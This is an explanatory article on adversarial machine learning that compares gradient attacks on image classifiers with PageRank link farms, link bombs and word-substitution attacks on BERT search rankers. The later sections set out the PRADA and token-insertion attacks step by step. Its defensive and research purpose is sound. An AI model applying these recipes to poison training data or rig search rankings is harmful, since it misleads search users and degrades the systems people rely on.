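# Adversarial attacks on search rankings, crowdsourced answers and social-network links, compared with attacks on image classifiers

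## Image-classifier attacks as an optimisation problem

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an automated system's input, chosen to make the system produce the output the attacker wants. In the best-known examples, the system is an image classifier, a program that assigns photographs to categories, and the attacker adjusts the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers have used related methods to attack search engines, services that pool answers from crowds, and programs that infer who knows whom in a social network. These systems also turn data from strangers into outputs that somebody would like to control. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defences against them.

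Researchers attacked spam filters before they attacked image classifiers. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2018), dates the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a filter and leave the message readable. Spammers used similar methods by hand, misspelling words that filters associated with spam and adding innocent ones. In 2005 they began to hide the text inside attached images. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images with noise. Work on deep neural networks followed in 2013, and the image results drew so much attention that many later papers treated them as the field's beginning, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception.

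### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. A classifier is a function *f* that takes such a list, *x*, and returns a probability for each category. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, written θ, and a modern image network has tens or hundreds of millions of them. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018), a survey of machine-learning security, describes how training works through examples with known answers and adjusts θ to minimise a loss function, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. A common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct category. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

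The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per adjustable number, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that number alone increases slightly. Training computes the gradient with respect to the network's parameters and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to the image's pixels. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so anyone who can train a network already has the tool for attacking it.

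### The general formula

Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, writes the attack as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta:\; c(\delta)\le \epsilon} \; l\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y_T\big)$$

Here δ is the perturbation, the change the attacker makes to the input *x*. The attacker wants the output *y_T*, and *l* is the loss measured against that target. The function *c* gives the cost of a perturbation, and the budget ε is the limit on that cost. The attacker looks for the perturbation within this budget that brings the output closest to the target. This is a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack, any error will do, so the attacker maximises the loss for the correct label instead.

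For images, the cost is usually a norm, which measures the size of δ. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel value; the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. Both norms are rough proxies for whether a person would notice the change, and Vorobeychik calls the usual cost functions highly stylised.

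In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation of an image, measured by the Euclidean norm, that would make a network output a wrong category of their choice. Finding the exact minimum is hard in general, because the loss of a deep network rises and falls irregularly as the pixels change, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. This method worked on every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified a series of barely altered photographs as ostriches.

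The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy to zero with adversarial perturbations whose standard deviation was about 0.06, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

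### One step along the gradient

Why should a direction exist in which so little change does so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with the simplest possible model, a linear score. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation δ changes the score by the sum of the products *w_i δ_i*. Suppose that no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. The attacker does best by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Every term then pushes the same way, and the score rises by

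$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

where *n* is the number of input values and *m* the mean absolute weight.

For the image of 150,528 values, with a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 1/255 (the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record), each value shifts the score by at most about 0.00004 on average. Together, the values can shift it by 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9. If a logistic function converts the score into a probability, a move from −3 to 2.9 raises that probability from about 5% to about 95%. If the attacker picked the signs at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift would be about 0.015. The maximum norm limits the size of each change but not the number of values changed, so the attack gets stronger as the number of inputs grows.

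A deep network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss changes almost as if it were, and the gradient then plays the part of the weights. Replacing *w* by the gradient gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here *J* is the training loss and ∇ₓ its gradient with respect to the pixels. This is the untargeted form; a targeted attack uses the loss against *y_T* and steps the opposite way to reduce it. The calculation needs one gradient. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a large budget that still leaves the digits readable to people, Goodfellow and colleagues made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

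The sign attack's success does not prove Goodfellow's explanation for it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of local linearity and found that many of the network's linear pieces lay between the original image and the adversarial one. The pieces were more tightly packed in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Goodfellow's argument is sound for linear models and provides a useful recipe for attacking deep networks, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

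### Many small steps

Where the loss surface bends, one long step in the direction that looked best at the start can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

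The step size is α, and *S* is the set of perturbations within the budget. Π is projection, which moves the image back to the nearest allowed one if a step leaves that set. For the maximum norm, projection clips each pixel's change to the budget. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2, five upward steps in a row would raise a pixel value 10 levels above the original, so projection returns it to 8 levels above.

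An iterative search can get stuck at a poor local maximum, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point mattered. For each of five images per dataset, they ran the attack from 100,000 random points inside the budget. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that their search might have missed isolated, stronger perturbations.

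All this assumes that inputs can change by small amounts, but words, votes and links cannot. For discrete data like these, Vorobeychik points to local search, which tries individual changes and keeps those that help. The simplest version is a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly makes the single change with the largest immediate effect until the budget runs out.

### Attacks on the data a system learns from

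The attacks so far are evasion: the system has finished training, and the attacker alters one of its inputs. In a poisoning attack he alters the data from which the system learns or computes its estimates. Vorobeychik gives the general form, in which *D* is the original dataset and *D′* the attacker's version of it:

$$\max_{D'}\; U(\theta(D')) - c(D,D') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(D') \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{d\in D'} l(d,\theta)$$

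*U* is the value of the resulting model to the attacker, and *c* is again the cost of the change. The constraint on the right is the training procedure, which fits the parameters to whatever data it receives. This makes the problem bilevel, meaning that one optimisation contains another. To judge any candidate change, the attacker must work out how the system will re-estimate its parameters, which for a large model means a full training run per candidate. Researchers therefore often assume an inner problem simple enough that a set of equations describes its solution, and then optimise over those equations.

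Papernot and colleagues separate poisoning by modification, where the attacker edits existing records, from poisoning by injection, where he adds new ones. Injection needs no break-in if the system accepts contributions from the public, and a rule of one contribution per person does not stop an attacker who can pass for many people. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party controls many accounts, pages or workers that the system counts as independent. If 60 honest workers split 35 to 25 on a question, 11 fake workers are enough to reverse the majority. The attacker's budget is the number of identities he can control, and each false answer may look ordinary.

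### What the attacker knows

The gradient attacks above are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, he sees only the model's outputs. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker knows what the system is for and roughly what kind of data it works on. Without some idea of these, he could not choose changes that have any effect.

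One black-box method is to query the system repeatedly and keep the changes that move its output towards the attacker's goal. The other is to build a surrogate model, trained on similar data or on the target's own answers, compute the perturbation on it by white-box means, and submit the result to the target. This works only if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it succeeds against a system other than the one it was computed on. In Szegedy and colleagues' first experiments, perturbations computed for a digit classifier with two layers of 200 units caused a smaller network, with layers of 100 units, to misclassify 20.3% of the images. Random noise of greater magnitude caused no errors in the smaller network. Perturbations computed for the smaller network caused the larger one to misclassify only 6.6%, so transfer is uneven and depends a good deal on the choice of surrogate.

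### Adversarial training and certificates

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, sort most image defences into three families: training the model to classify perturbed images correctly, adding a detector that rejects suspicious ones, and "purifying" the input to remove the perturbation before classification. The training approach has held up best. Vorobeychik writes its aim as

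$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta:\; c(\delta)\le\epsilon} l\big(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is an untargeted attack on training image *x_i*, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, the procedure alternates between the two. It attacks a batch of images, updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and then computes new perturbations against the updated model.

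Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with one-step attacks and cut the error on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then found that, at large budgets, networks trained on one-step attacks had no resistance to multi-step attacks, because they had fitted the narrow set of perturbations that the one-step method generates. Training against seven-step attacks worked better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a budget of 8/255, their network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step white-box attack and 45.8% under twenty steps. When the seven-step perturbations came from a separately trained copy of the robust network, accuracy was 64.2%. When they came from a copy with ordinary training, it was 86.0%, so perturbations from a poorly matched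 surrogate barely reduced accuracy. Mądry and colleagues concluded in 2017 that secure neural networks were "within reach", although they called the CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory.

The inner maximum is the worst perturbation that exists, but an attack may find only a weaker one, so measured robustness is an upper limit on the true figure. Robustness certificates give a lower limit, because each one proves that no perturbation within a stated budget can change a given output. For the linear score above, a budget of 1/255 shifts the score by at most 5.9, so an image that lies 7 above the decision threshold must keep its category, while an image that lies 4 above it has no such guarantee. For deep networks, an exact answer is seldom practical, so the proof uses a cautious bound, which leaves some images without a certificate even though no attack on them would succeed. A certificate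 also covers only its own budget, and does not rule out errors caused by a slightly larger change or a rotation of the picture.

### Why so many defences failed

Most published defences came with no proof, only a report that known attacks had failed against them. Other researchers then designed adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the particular defence, and showed that the claims were wrong. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective; *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number above fifty. Breaking a single defence is no longer considered a research contribution, and the well-known attack papers each broke eight, nine, ten or thirteen.

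Carlini and colleagues name gradient masking and obfuscation as the most common cause of the false claims. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of a few coarse levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere. Projected gradient descent then never moves from its starting point, and the defended model appears to withstand the attack. The damaging perturbations still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can look for them by replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, transferring a perturbation from an undefended surrogate, or searching without gradients.

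Attacks can be poorly tested too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that the comparisons researchers use to choose attacks often have methodological flaws. A model can then pass a robustness test because the attack was weak. Public leaderboards were one response to weak testing. They used fixed attacks and banned defences whose random or non-differentiable parts make them hard to evaluate.

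### How robust the best classifiers are now

The main leaderboard is RobustBench, which scores image classifiers under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods. Without adversarial training or something like it, a classifier has almost no chance: *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly all such models below 10% accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The figures for the most robust model on each of two datasets, against the most accurate ordinary model, are these:

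| Dataset and budget (maximum norm) | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories), 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The 75.28% figure is a large gain on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, though the comparison is rough because the attacks differ. A quarter of the images are still misclassified under a change of about 3% of the brightness range, on a dataset that ordinary models classify almost perfectly. Robustness also lowers accuracy on clean images, by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet compared with ordinary models of the same architecture. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may miss more recent work. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness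 to small perturbations a "toy" problem, yet judge it largely unsolved, in *Position*, a paper that appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026.

A high score within a pixel budget also does not mean that a model draws its categories where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, with one favouring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used matched individual human answers about half the time, from 48.6% to 51.3%. The design guarantees an average of one half, because the two classifiers always disagree about their picture and exactly one of them can match the person. These figures are therefore weaker evidence than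 the results from 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. Those models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

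## Link farms and PageRank

Search engines rank pages partly by the links between them, and anyone who can publish a web page can create links. The best-known link-based ranking method is PageRank, which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, described with two colleagues in 1998. It treats a link as a vote of trust in the linked page, and votes from important pages count for more.

Spammers seek high rankings because they make money from visitors, and people rarely click beyond the first few search results. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010), a survey of attempts to manipulate search engines, gives estimates that a typical spammer in 2005 earned about 6 dollars for each sale of Viagra and 20 to 40 dollars for each new member of a pornographic site. Few visitors bought anything, so a spammer needed millions of page views. The survey also cites a study by Eiron and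 colleagues, who ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 owed their position to link manipulation.

### How PageRank scores a page

Imagine someone who surfs the web at random. At each step, with probability *d*, he follows a random link on the current page. Otherwise he jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of his time that he spends there in the long run:

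$$p_i = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{j\to i}\frac{p_j}{m_j}$$

Here *N* is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page *j* that links to page *i*, and *m_j* is the number of links on page *j*. The damping factor *d* is usually 0.85. Because the scores appear on both sides of the formula, the search engine starts every page at 1/*N* and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. In this version, a page with no outgoing links passes on none of its score. If every page has outgoing links, the average score stays at 1/*N*.

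The weak point is the first term, which gives every page (1 − *d*)/*N* just for existing. The page can pass 85% of that to any page its owner chooses. As Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* points out, an additional page on a web server costs almost nothing. A spammer can therefore poison the data by injection, adding pages and links to the graph from which the search engine computes its scores. This is also a Sybil attack, since the formula counts each new page as an independent voter.

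### The best farm for a single target

A link farm is a group of pages that exist to raise the score of one or a few others. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) worked out the best structure for a spammer with one target page and *k* boosting pages. Each boosting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Some score, *L*, may also come from outside the farm, for instance through a link the spammer has posted in a comment on someone else's blog.

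A boosting page gets its minimum score plus an equal share of what the target passes on, so its score *b* is

$$b = \frac{1-d}{N} + \frac{d\,p}{k}$$

where *p* is the target's score. The target collects the outside contribution, its own minimum, and a fraction *d* of the score of every boosting page:

$$p = L + \frac{1-d}{N} + d\,k\,b$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$p = L + \frac{(1-d)(1+dk)}{N} + d^2 p$$

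The last term is the target's own score, which returns after two steps with a loss at each. Collecting *p* on the left and dividing by 1 − *d*², which equals (1 − *d*)(1 + *d*), gives the result:

$$p = \frac{L}{1-d^2} + \frac{1+dk}{(1+d)N}$$

With *d* = 0.85, 1,000 boosting pages, a web of 1,000,000 pages and no links from outside the farm, the target's score is 851/(1.85 × 1,000,000), or about 0.00046. That is 460 times the average score. If the target did not link back to the boosting pages, the *d*²*p* term would disappear and the score would be only about 0.00013. Linking back multiplies the score by 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6.

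Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. A link from one boosting page to another adds a step to the score's route to the target, and 15% is lost at each step. A link out of the farm passes score to outside pages. The target may link back to all the boosting pages or to just one, because either way all the score it passes on returns. Linking back also lets a search engine's crawler find every other page in the farm once it has found the target.

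Links from outside the farm also help the spammer. Suppose a page with 100 times the average score has 50 links, one of which the spammer planted. By the formula, that link raises the target's score as much as 13 extra boosting pages would.

An attacker who alters an image needs a gradient or, without one, many queries, and must start again for each new image. A spammer building a link farm needs neither, because PageRank's equations are public and linear, and solving them gives a single design that works whatever the rest of the web looks like. He does not need to know *N*. He is limited by money and pages, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list the expenses of the pages as domain registration, hosting, hardware and time. He faces no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes, although a farm that is too conspicuous may be found.

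Spammers had found these structures without the algebra. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina acknowledged that all the techniques they analysed were already in wide use, and Search Engine Roundtable covered their paper under the headline *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* (2005). But spammers could not calculate their final position in the results. As Castillo and Davison note, spammers did not know which features a search engine used, so they tried to manipulate every signal they thought it might use. By 2010, PageRank was probably a small part of the final ordering.

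### Alliances between farms

Two spammers can both raise their target pages' scores by linking the targets to each other instead of back to their own boosting pages. If each spammer has 1,000 boosting pages, each target's score rises from 460 to 851 times the average. In a lone farm, the target passes 85% of its score to boosting pages that nobody is meant to visit, and gets only part of it back. In the alliance, that share goes directly to the other target, and the boosting pages are left with the minimum score.

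In larger alliances, who gains depends on how the farms link to each other. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina considered ten farms, with 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 boosting pages. When every target linked to every other, all ten farms gained, and the smallest gained the most. When the targets formed a ring, each linking to the next, the largest farm scored lower than it would have alone, so its owner would do better to leave the alliance or demand payment from the others to stay.

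### Link bombs

Sometimes people create links to promote a page they do not control. In a link bomb, many authors link to the same page with the same wording, so that the page ranks highly for that phrase. An early link bomb, in 2001, used the words "talentless hack" to link to the blog of its creator's friend. During the 2004 US presidential election, a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's home page first. Some link bombs needed as few as 25 links.

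Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail (2011), in *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs*, asked how such a group should arrange its links. A link from a high-scoring page is worth more, so it seems that the members might first raise one another's scores. For a small web that contains only the group and a target with no outgoing links, their formulas give these results for 1,000 attacking pages and a damping factor of 0.85:

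| Links among the attackers, all of whom also link to the target | Target's score, as a multiple of its score before the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 851 |
| All the others link to one member | 787 |
| Each links to the next in a cycle | 740 |
| Each links to every other | 6.6 |

Adalı and colleagues proved that the first arrangement is also best on any larger web. Score loses 15% at each link, so less reaches the target when it goes through another member than when it goes directly. The fully connected group does so badly because each member divides its vote among 1,000 pages, only one of which is the target.

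Raising the target's score does not guarantee it a higher place, because the attack might also raise a rival's score. Direct links to the target are provably best for its ranking as well as its score. With direct links, the attackers' score can reach a rival only through the target, and any rival that still ranks above the target would also do so under any other arrangement of the attackers' links.

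An optimal link bomb is hard to police because its members don't link to one another. A search engine has no central pages to identify as the source of the attack, and the links to the target look independent. Attackers can hide further by all linking to the same intermediate page instead of the target, although finding the best one requires knowledge of the whole graph. Search Engine Roundtable reported in January 2007 that Google had changed its link analysis to deal with link bombs.

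### Choosing among existing pages

The boosting pages in a link farm are interchangeable, so it matters little which ones are used. Someone who buys or asks for links from existing pages has a harder problem, because they must choose the *k* pages that would raise the target's score most. Olsen, Viglas and Zvedeniouk (2012) report in *An Approximation Algorithm for the Link Building Problem* that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the web. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the optimum either. A single link is easy to choose, because one can try every page in turn.

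The obvious shortcut, taking the pages with the highest score per link (counting the new link), can give the target far less score than other choices. Olsen and colleagues showed this by constructing a web that contains a ring of pages, each linking only to the next. Score circulates in the ring and makes every page in it look valuable. Once one of these pages links to the target, half of the score it passes on leaves the ring, and the other pages lose much of their worth. The web also contains pages that look slightly worse but have separate sources of score. Links from these pages can give the target almost 13.8 times the score that the shortcut achieves.

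Their own method is a greedy algorithm. At each step it adds the link that most increases the chance that the random surfer, starting anywhere, reaches the target before his next jump. A link never increases this chance more when added later than when added earlier, so the algorithm achieves at least 63% of the best possible chance. The target's score also depends on how often the surfer returns after arriving. That factor lies between 1 and 3.6, the same 3.6 that a farm gains by linking back. Together, these limits mean that the optimal score is at most about 5.7 times the greedy result.

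*PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection* (2009) shows that an owner who may switch any of a given set of links on or off can find the best combination in polynomial time. It conjectures that the problem becomes NP-hard if the number of active links is capped. Researchers later used related PageRank mathematics to compute robustness certificates for neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

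### TrustRank

The farm's extra PageRank comes from random jumps that land on its boosting pages. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed sending the jumps only to pages that a person had checked. They relied on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

To find useful pages for an expert to check, the method reverses every link on the web and computes PageRank on the result. This gives high scores to pages from which a reader can reach many others. The expert examines the highest-scoring pages and keeps the good ones as seeds. The method then computes PageRank on the original web, but with every random jump landing on a seed. Trust spreads from the seeds along the links, divided among the links on each page and reduced by 15% at each step.

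The term (1 + *dk*)/((1 + *d*)*N*) disappears from the formula for the farm because no jump reaches the boosting pages. Only the contribution from outside remains, and it now consists of trust. The farm of 1,000 pages with no outside links gets a score of zero, and adding another million pages would not raise it.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested this on the August 2003 index of AltaVista, then a major search engine, and grouped its billions of pages into 31 million sites. Many of the best candidates for seeds were spam sites that copied a well-known web directory to attract links or to gain credit for linking to good sites. The researchers kept only candidates listed in a major directory. They examined 1,250 of these by hand and chose 178, each with an identifiable owner such as a university, a company or a government body.

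For the test, they sorted all the sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total PageRank. The first group held 86 sites and the last held 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each group and could classify 748 of the 1,000 as good or spam. Almost 20% of the classified sites from the second group were spam, and the share reached 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. When they sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained virtually no spam.

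TrustRank was much less useful lower in the ranking. Among the sampled sites in its top ten groups, 86% were good, barely more than the 82% in the whole sample, and those groups left out 45% of the good sites. More than a third of all sites had no incoming links and so received no trust, whatever their quality. The labels are also a weakness, because the paper's first author assigned them himself after watching search-engine staff at work.

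To get around TrustRank, spammers must obtain links from trusted pages. They already posted links on unmoderated message boards and built "honey pots", useful pages such as copies of software manuals, which attracted honest links and carried hidden links to spam. Both tactics raise *L*, the only part of the farm's incoming PageRank that TrustRank leaves intact. A narrow set of seeds may also favour some subjects over others, so *Topical TrustRank* uses separate seed sets for different topics.

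### Detecting farms

Search engines also try to find link farms and remove them, and their spam policies still list removal as a penalty. Early farms were easy to spot because they were generated by programs. On the ordinary web, the number of pages falls smoothly as the number of links per page rises. Fetterly and colleagues looked for link counts that occurred far more often than expected, such as thousands of pages with exactly the same number of incoming links. Most of the pages they found were spam. Spammers responded by building irregular farms, which were less obvious but produced slightly lower scores.

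Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe two methods that do not depend on a regular shape. One, from Zhang and colleagues, compares a group's total PageRank with the amount that flows in from outside the group. Internal links can multiply that inflow by at most 1/(1 − *d*), or about 6.7, and the two allied targets described above reach this limit. A ratio close to the limit shows that the group is concentrating score very efficiently, but does not show why. Bloggers who often cite one another can produce the same ratio.

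The other method measures how much of a page's score depends on unverified pages. It computes the ordinary score *p*, then a second score *p̃* with random jumps only to known good pages, and takes

$$\frac{p-\tilde p}{p}$$

as the page's relative "spam mass". For a farm with no outside links, the second score is zero and the spam mass is 1. On the AltaVista index, this method flagged about 25,000 of the 31 million sites, and around 95% of those were targets of very large farms. That shows few false alarms, but not how many farms escaped. A target that gets most of its score from planted links on good pages has a low spam mass, so the same tactic that defeats TrustRank works here too.

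### Removing the profit

A search engine can also change its ranking method so that link farms gain less, even if nobody identifies them. *Adversarial Web Search* describes Hopcroft and Sheldon's proposal to rank pages by how soon the random surfer first reaches them. Later visits don't count, so a page cannot improve its own position by linking back, which removes the factor of 3.6. Boosting pages still help, however, as long as random jumps can land on them.

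Another approach is to count all the pages on one internet domain as a single page. If a spammer's 1,000 boosting pages share a domain and the target has its own, *k* falls to 1 and the target's score falls from 460 times the average to exactly the average. To get the old score back, the spammer must register 1,000 domains. At a few dollars each, the domains cost several thousand dollars, which may deter someone who earns a few dollars per sale but not a large operation. The measure also does little against collusion, in which the owners of separate sites agree to link to one another, because they have already paid for their domains.

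## Changing a document's words to deceive a neural ranker

Search engines also compare a page's words with the user's query, and a page's owner can change those words. Early spammers repeated popular search terms until filters began to detect the repetition. Many search engines now order their results with neural networks, which respond to a text's meaning as well as to matching words. Attacks on these networks resemble image attacks more than link farms do, because the attacker makes small changes to a trained model's input.

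### How a neural ranker works

A ranker is a model that scores documents for a query and orders them by score. Many neural rankers are built on BERT, a language network that Google published in 2018. BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers called an embedding. The ranker receives the query and the document as one text with a marker between them, so it can relate every word of the query to every word of the document. Its output is a single number, the relevance score *f(q, d)*. In training, it processes a query *q* with a relevant document *d⁺* and an irrelevant one *d⁻*, and adjusts its parameters to reduce

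$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - f(q,d^+) + f(q,d^-)\big)$$

This is called a hinge loss. It falls to zero once the relevant document leads by at least one point.

The neural ranker has to run once for every document it scores, which would take far too long for millions of pages. Search engines therefore work in two stages. A faster method retrieves perhaps 100 or 1,000 candidates, and the neural ranker reorders them. The first stage often uses BM25, which counts the query's words in each document, gives rare words more weight and corrects for document length.

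Researchers usually attack the neural ranker using documents that the search engine has already retrieved. In a real search, the engine must also retrieve the altered document before the ranker can score it. If an attacker swaps a query word in the document for a synonym, the engine could fail to retrieve the document.

### The attacker's problem

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, posed the attack as a search for an altered document *d̂* such that

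$$\mathrm{Rank}(q,\hat d) < \mathrm{Rank}(q,d) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(d,\hat d)\ge\epsilon$$

Rank 1 is the top result. Sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning by comparing the lists of numbers that another neural network produces from them. The budget consists of the minimum similarity ε and a cap on the number of altered words. Like the pixel norms, these limits are only proxies for what a reader would notice.

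Ranks, like words, do not change smoothly: a document's rank stays the same until its score passes a competitor's. PRADA therefore replaces the rank with a smoother quantity, summed over the other documents *d_j* in the results:

$$L = \sum_j \max\big(0,\; 1 - f_s(q,\hat d) + f_s(q,d_j)\big)$$

Here *f_s* is the score from a surrogate model. If the target document scores 2.5 and a competitor 3.0, the competitor adds 1.5 to the loss. That amount shrinks as the target's score rises and reaches zero at 4.0.

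### PRADA step by step

PRADA is a black-box attack in which the attacker sees only the order of the results, not their scores. The attacker first sends the ranker many queries and records the top 100 results for each. The attacker then labels the top result relevant and the other 99 irrelevant, and trains a separate copy of BERT on these labels as a surrogate for the ranker.

Next, the attacker looks for the words that matter most. He computes the gradient of *L* with respect to each token's embedding and selects the tokens with the largest gradients, up to 50 in a web page or 20 in a short passage.

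He then shifts the embeddings of these tokens with three steps of projected gradient descent. Wu and colleagues left out the projection because keeping the embeddings close to their starting points weakened the attack. The shifted embeddings don't correspond to real words, but they give him a direction to move in.

For each selected token, the attacker lists near-synonyms and picks the one whose embedding best matches the token's shifted embedding. He substitutes it in the document and queries the real ranker again. He keeps the new word if the document has moved up and otherwise restores the old one, then tries the next token. This greedy algorithm needs at most 50 queries per page, in addition to those for the surrogate.

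Wu and colleagues tested PRADA on a BERT ranker with MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark from Microsoft. Its web pages average 1,129 words and its passages average 58. For each of 200 queries, they attacked nine documents that initially ranked between 11 and 100. PRADA raised the rank of 96.7% of the pages by changing only 4.0% of their words, and 91.4% of the passages by changing 7.8%. Simple keyword stuffing, which overwrites part of the text with the query's terms, raised 93.1% of the pages and 99.5% of the passages, but its changes were easier to spot than PRADA's.

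Most of PRADA's success came from testing real words on the target ranker. When the researchers shifted the embeddings at random instead of along the gradient, 94.7% of the pages still moved up. When they chose the words to replace at random, 86.1% did. But when they replaced all the chosen words at once, without the synonym list or the repeated queries, the success rate fell to 39.6%.

Three people then rated 360 original pages, 360 altered by PRADA and 360 stuffed with search terms. They judged 88% of the originals, 85% of the PRADA pages and 6% of the stuffed pages to be unaltered. A search engine that removed every page they suspected would therefore remove 12% of the originals and only 15% of the PRADA pages. At its strictest setting, a spam filter that measures the use of search terms flagged 99.4% of the stuffed pages but only 19.2% of PRADA's.

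PRADA preserved meaning less well. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means a reader can still understand the original information, the PRADA pages averaged 1.37. In one example, a page about Japan's government moved from rank 60 to rank 35, but "it awards the vote" had become "he awards the vote".

In these tests, a rise of a single place could also count as a success, though it is worth little to a site owner unless the document reaches the top ten. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) ran PRADA against a different ranker in *Led to Mislead*, using passages that began between ranks 51 and 100. It raised 59.8% of them, but only 1.2% reached the top ten. A grammar checker also found about four times as many problems in PRADA's passages as in the originals.

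### A few added words, for one query or many

An attacker who adds words instead of replacing them has more freedom, since the additions need not be synonyms of anything. Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, studied this in a white-box setting. They inserted up to 20 placeholder tokens into a document and searched for the best words to put in their place. Replacing a token with embedding *x_i* by a word with embedding *v* changes the score by approximately

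$$(v - x_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{x_i} f(q,d)$$

One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary. The search keeps several of the best combinations and repeats the calculation until the score stops improving. To push a document down the ranking, the attacker looks for the most negative change instead.

In a set of short passages, adding three words lifted a passage, on average, from below rank 50 into the top three. Three words could also push a highly ranked passage into the last few places out of 100. Long web pages were more resistant, but seven words produced over 90% of the largest possible shift. The words had the most effect at the start of the document. Rankers often cut off the end of a long page because BERT can read only 512 tokens at a time, but even within that limit, the start mattered more than other positions.

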